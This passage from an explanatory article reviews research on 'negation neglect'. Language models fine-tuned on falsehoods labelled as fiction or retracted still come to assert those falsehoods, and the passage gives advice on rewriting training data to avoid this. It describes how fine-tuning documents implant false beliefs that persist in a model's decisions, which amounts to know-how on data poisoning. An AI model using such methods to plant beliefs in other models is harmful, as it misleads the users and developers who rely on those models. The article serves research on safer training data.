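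The training may have changed too little of the model. Researchers usually fine-tune large models with adapters, small sets of added weights, while the original weights stay fixed. Perhaps adapters can change a model's outputs without changing how it represents the world. Mayne and colleagues got similar results with adapters of different sizes, up to the largest that their training service allowed. This is some evidence against that explanation, but only training all the weights would settle the question.

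Models that have read the Harry Potter novels still know that Hogwarts is fictional, which might suggest that labels sometimes work. The explanation given is that the original training text also contains a huge number of ordinary sentences about Harry Potter as a series of books and films, which act like denials inside the sentence. In another informal test, the team trained on equal numbers of documents asserting a claim and documents denying it in this way. Belief in the more outrageous claims ended up close to zero.

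A model can also recognize fiction that isn't labelled as fiction. After training on documents about an earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023, Kimi K2.5 sometimes dismissed the event as the plot of the film *San Andreas*. Adding warnings to the documents never seemed to make such dismissals much more common. The Harry Potter objection therefore shows that models can learn what is fictional, but it doesn't show that they learn this from labels.

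The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Ivanov points out that when the documents repeated their warnings, negation neglect was weaker with fewer training steps. Ivanov also notes that later studies of a new effect often find it to be smaller than first reported.

### How this differs from the human failure

People who read that a story about Ed Sheeran is fabricated do not normally believe it. They may find a claim more credible after seeing it repeatedly, but Mayne and colleagues interpret the psychological research as showing that clear labels cancel this effect, at least in the short term.

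People remember a correction but fail to apply it everywhere, while the fine-tuned models behave as if there had been no correction. In the warehouse fire experiment, few of the students blamed the paint and gas when asked directly, whereas the models asserted the false claim outright. R was about 0.83 for readers of a retraction, not far below the model's 0.96, but the readers' figure came from indirect questions.

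Direct questions may exaggerate a false claim's influence on a model. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on unlabelled falsehoods such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When tested directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. The researchers also asked the models yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, then used a fixed rule to pick a capital from the answers. Training on the falsehoods raised the share of false picks by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

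A model can also answer a direct question correctly and still rely on the falsehood when making a choice. In one small model given less training on the false claims, 63 picks switched from the true capital to the false one, including 26 where the model still gave the true capital when tested directly. Mayne and colleagues' belief rates therefore can't show how much a labelled falsehood would affect an agent's decisions.

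The benefit of supplying the true version seems closer to the human result, since students also blamed the paint less once they had read about arson. But a model has no gap in a story to fill here, and may instead learn "Noah Lyles won" as a competing answer. If so, the true version should help just as much without a warning, which would be easy to test.

The source of a claim seems to matter less to models than to people. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to attribute the claims to well-known institutions, to fictional ones or to nobody, and the models' belief in them hardly changed. People are harder to correct when a false claim came from a credible source.

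### Writing the training data

The company with the email archive should rewrite its outdated emails instead of labelling them. If the price is now $41,000, the safest version is "The supplier charges $41,000." "The supplier no longer charges $48,000" is acceptable when the agent needs to know about the change, though the dentist example suggests the agent may still somewhat associate the supplier with the old figure.

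Tian and Rizoiu tested rewriting on real posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires that falsely claimed police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires, out of 183 who faced legal action of some kind. Models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected versions and 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text. Models trained on posts that corrected the figure to 24 but kept the misleading wording about arrests still repeated the false story.

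A language model could do much of the rewriting. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training documents in its context, write down what followed from them, and add these inferences to the training data. This closed most of the gap between fine-tuning on the documents and reading them in context, and fine-tuning sometimes did better. For labelled documents, the inferences would be sentences such as "Sheeran did not win; Noah Lyles did". Nobody seems to have tried this on retracted content, but it uses the model's ability to understand a warning that it reads in context.

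Some training has to include the false text word for word, since a model can't learn to handle withdrawn quotations without seeing any. The quotation should stay in the prompt, as in consistency training, because training the model to predict the whole file would also teach it to predict the false text, including the $48,000.

Training a model on examples of good behaviour is safer than training it on examples of bad behaviour with warnings attached. If the bad examples are unavoidable, accompanying them with a prompt that asks for the behaviour is likely to contain it better than using a prompt that forbids it.

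Developers should then test both the model's direct answers and its decisions, without the labels or prompts used in training. Mistakes at this stage are hard to undo. When Tian and Rizoiu trained their models on the truth after the falsehoods, the models regained the correct facts, but the decisions that depended on those facts did not fully recover.
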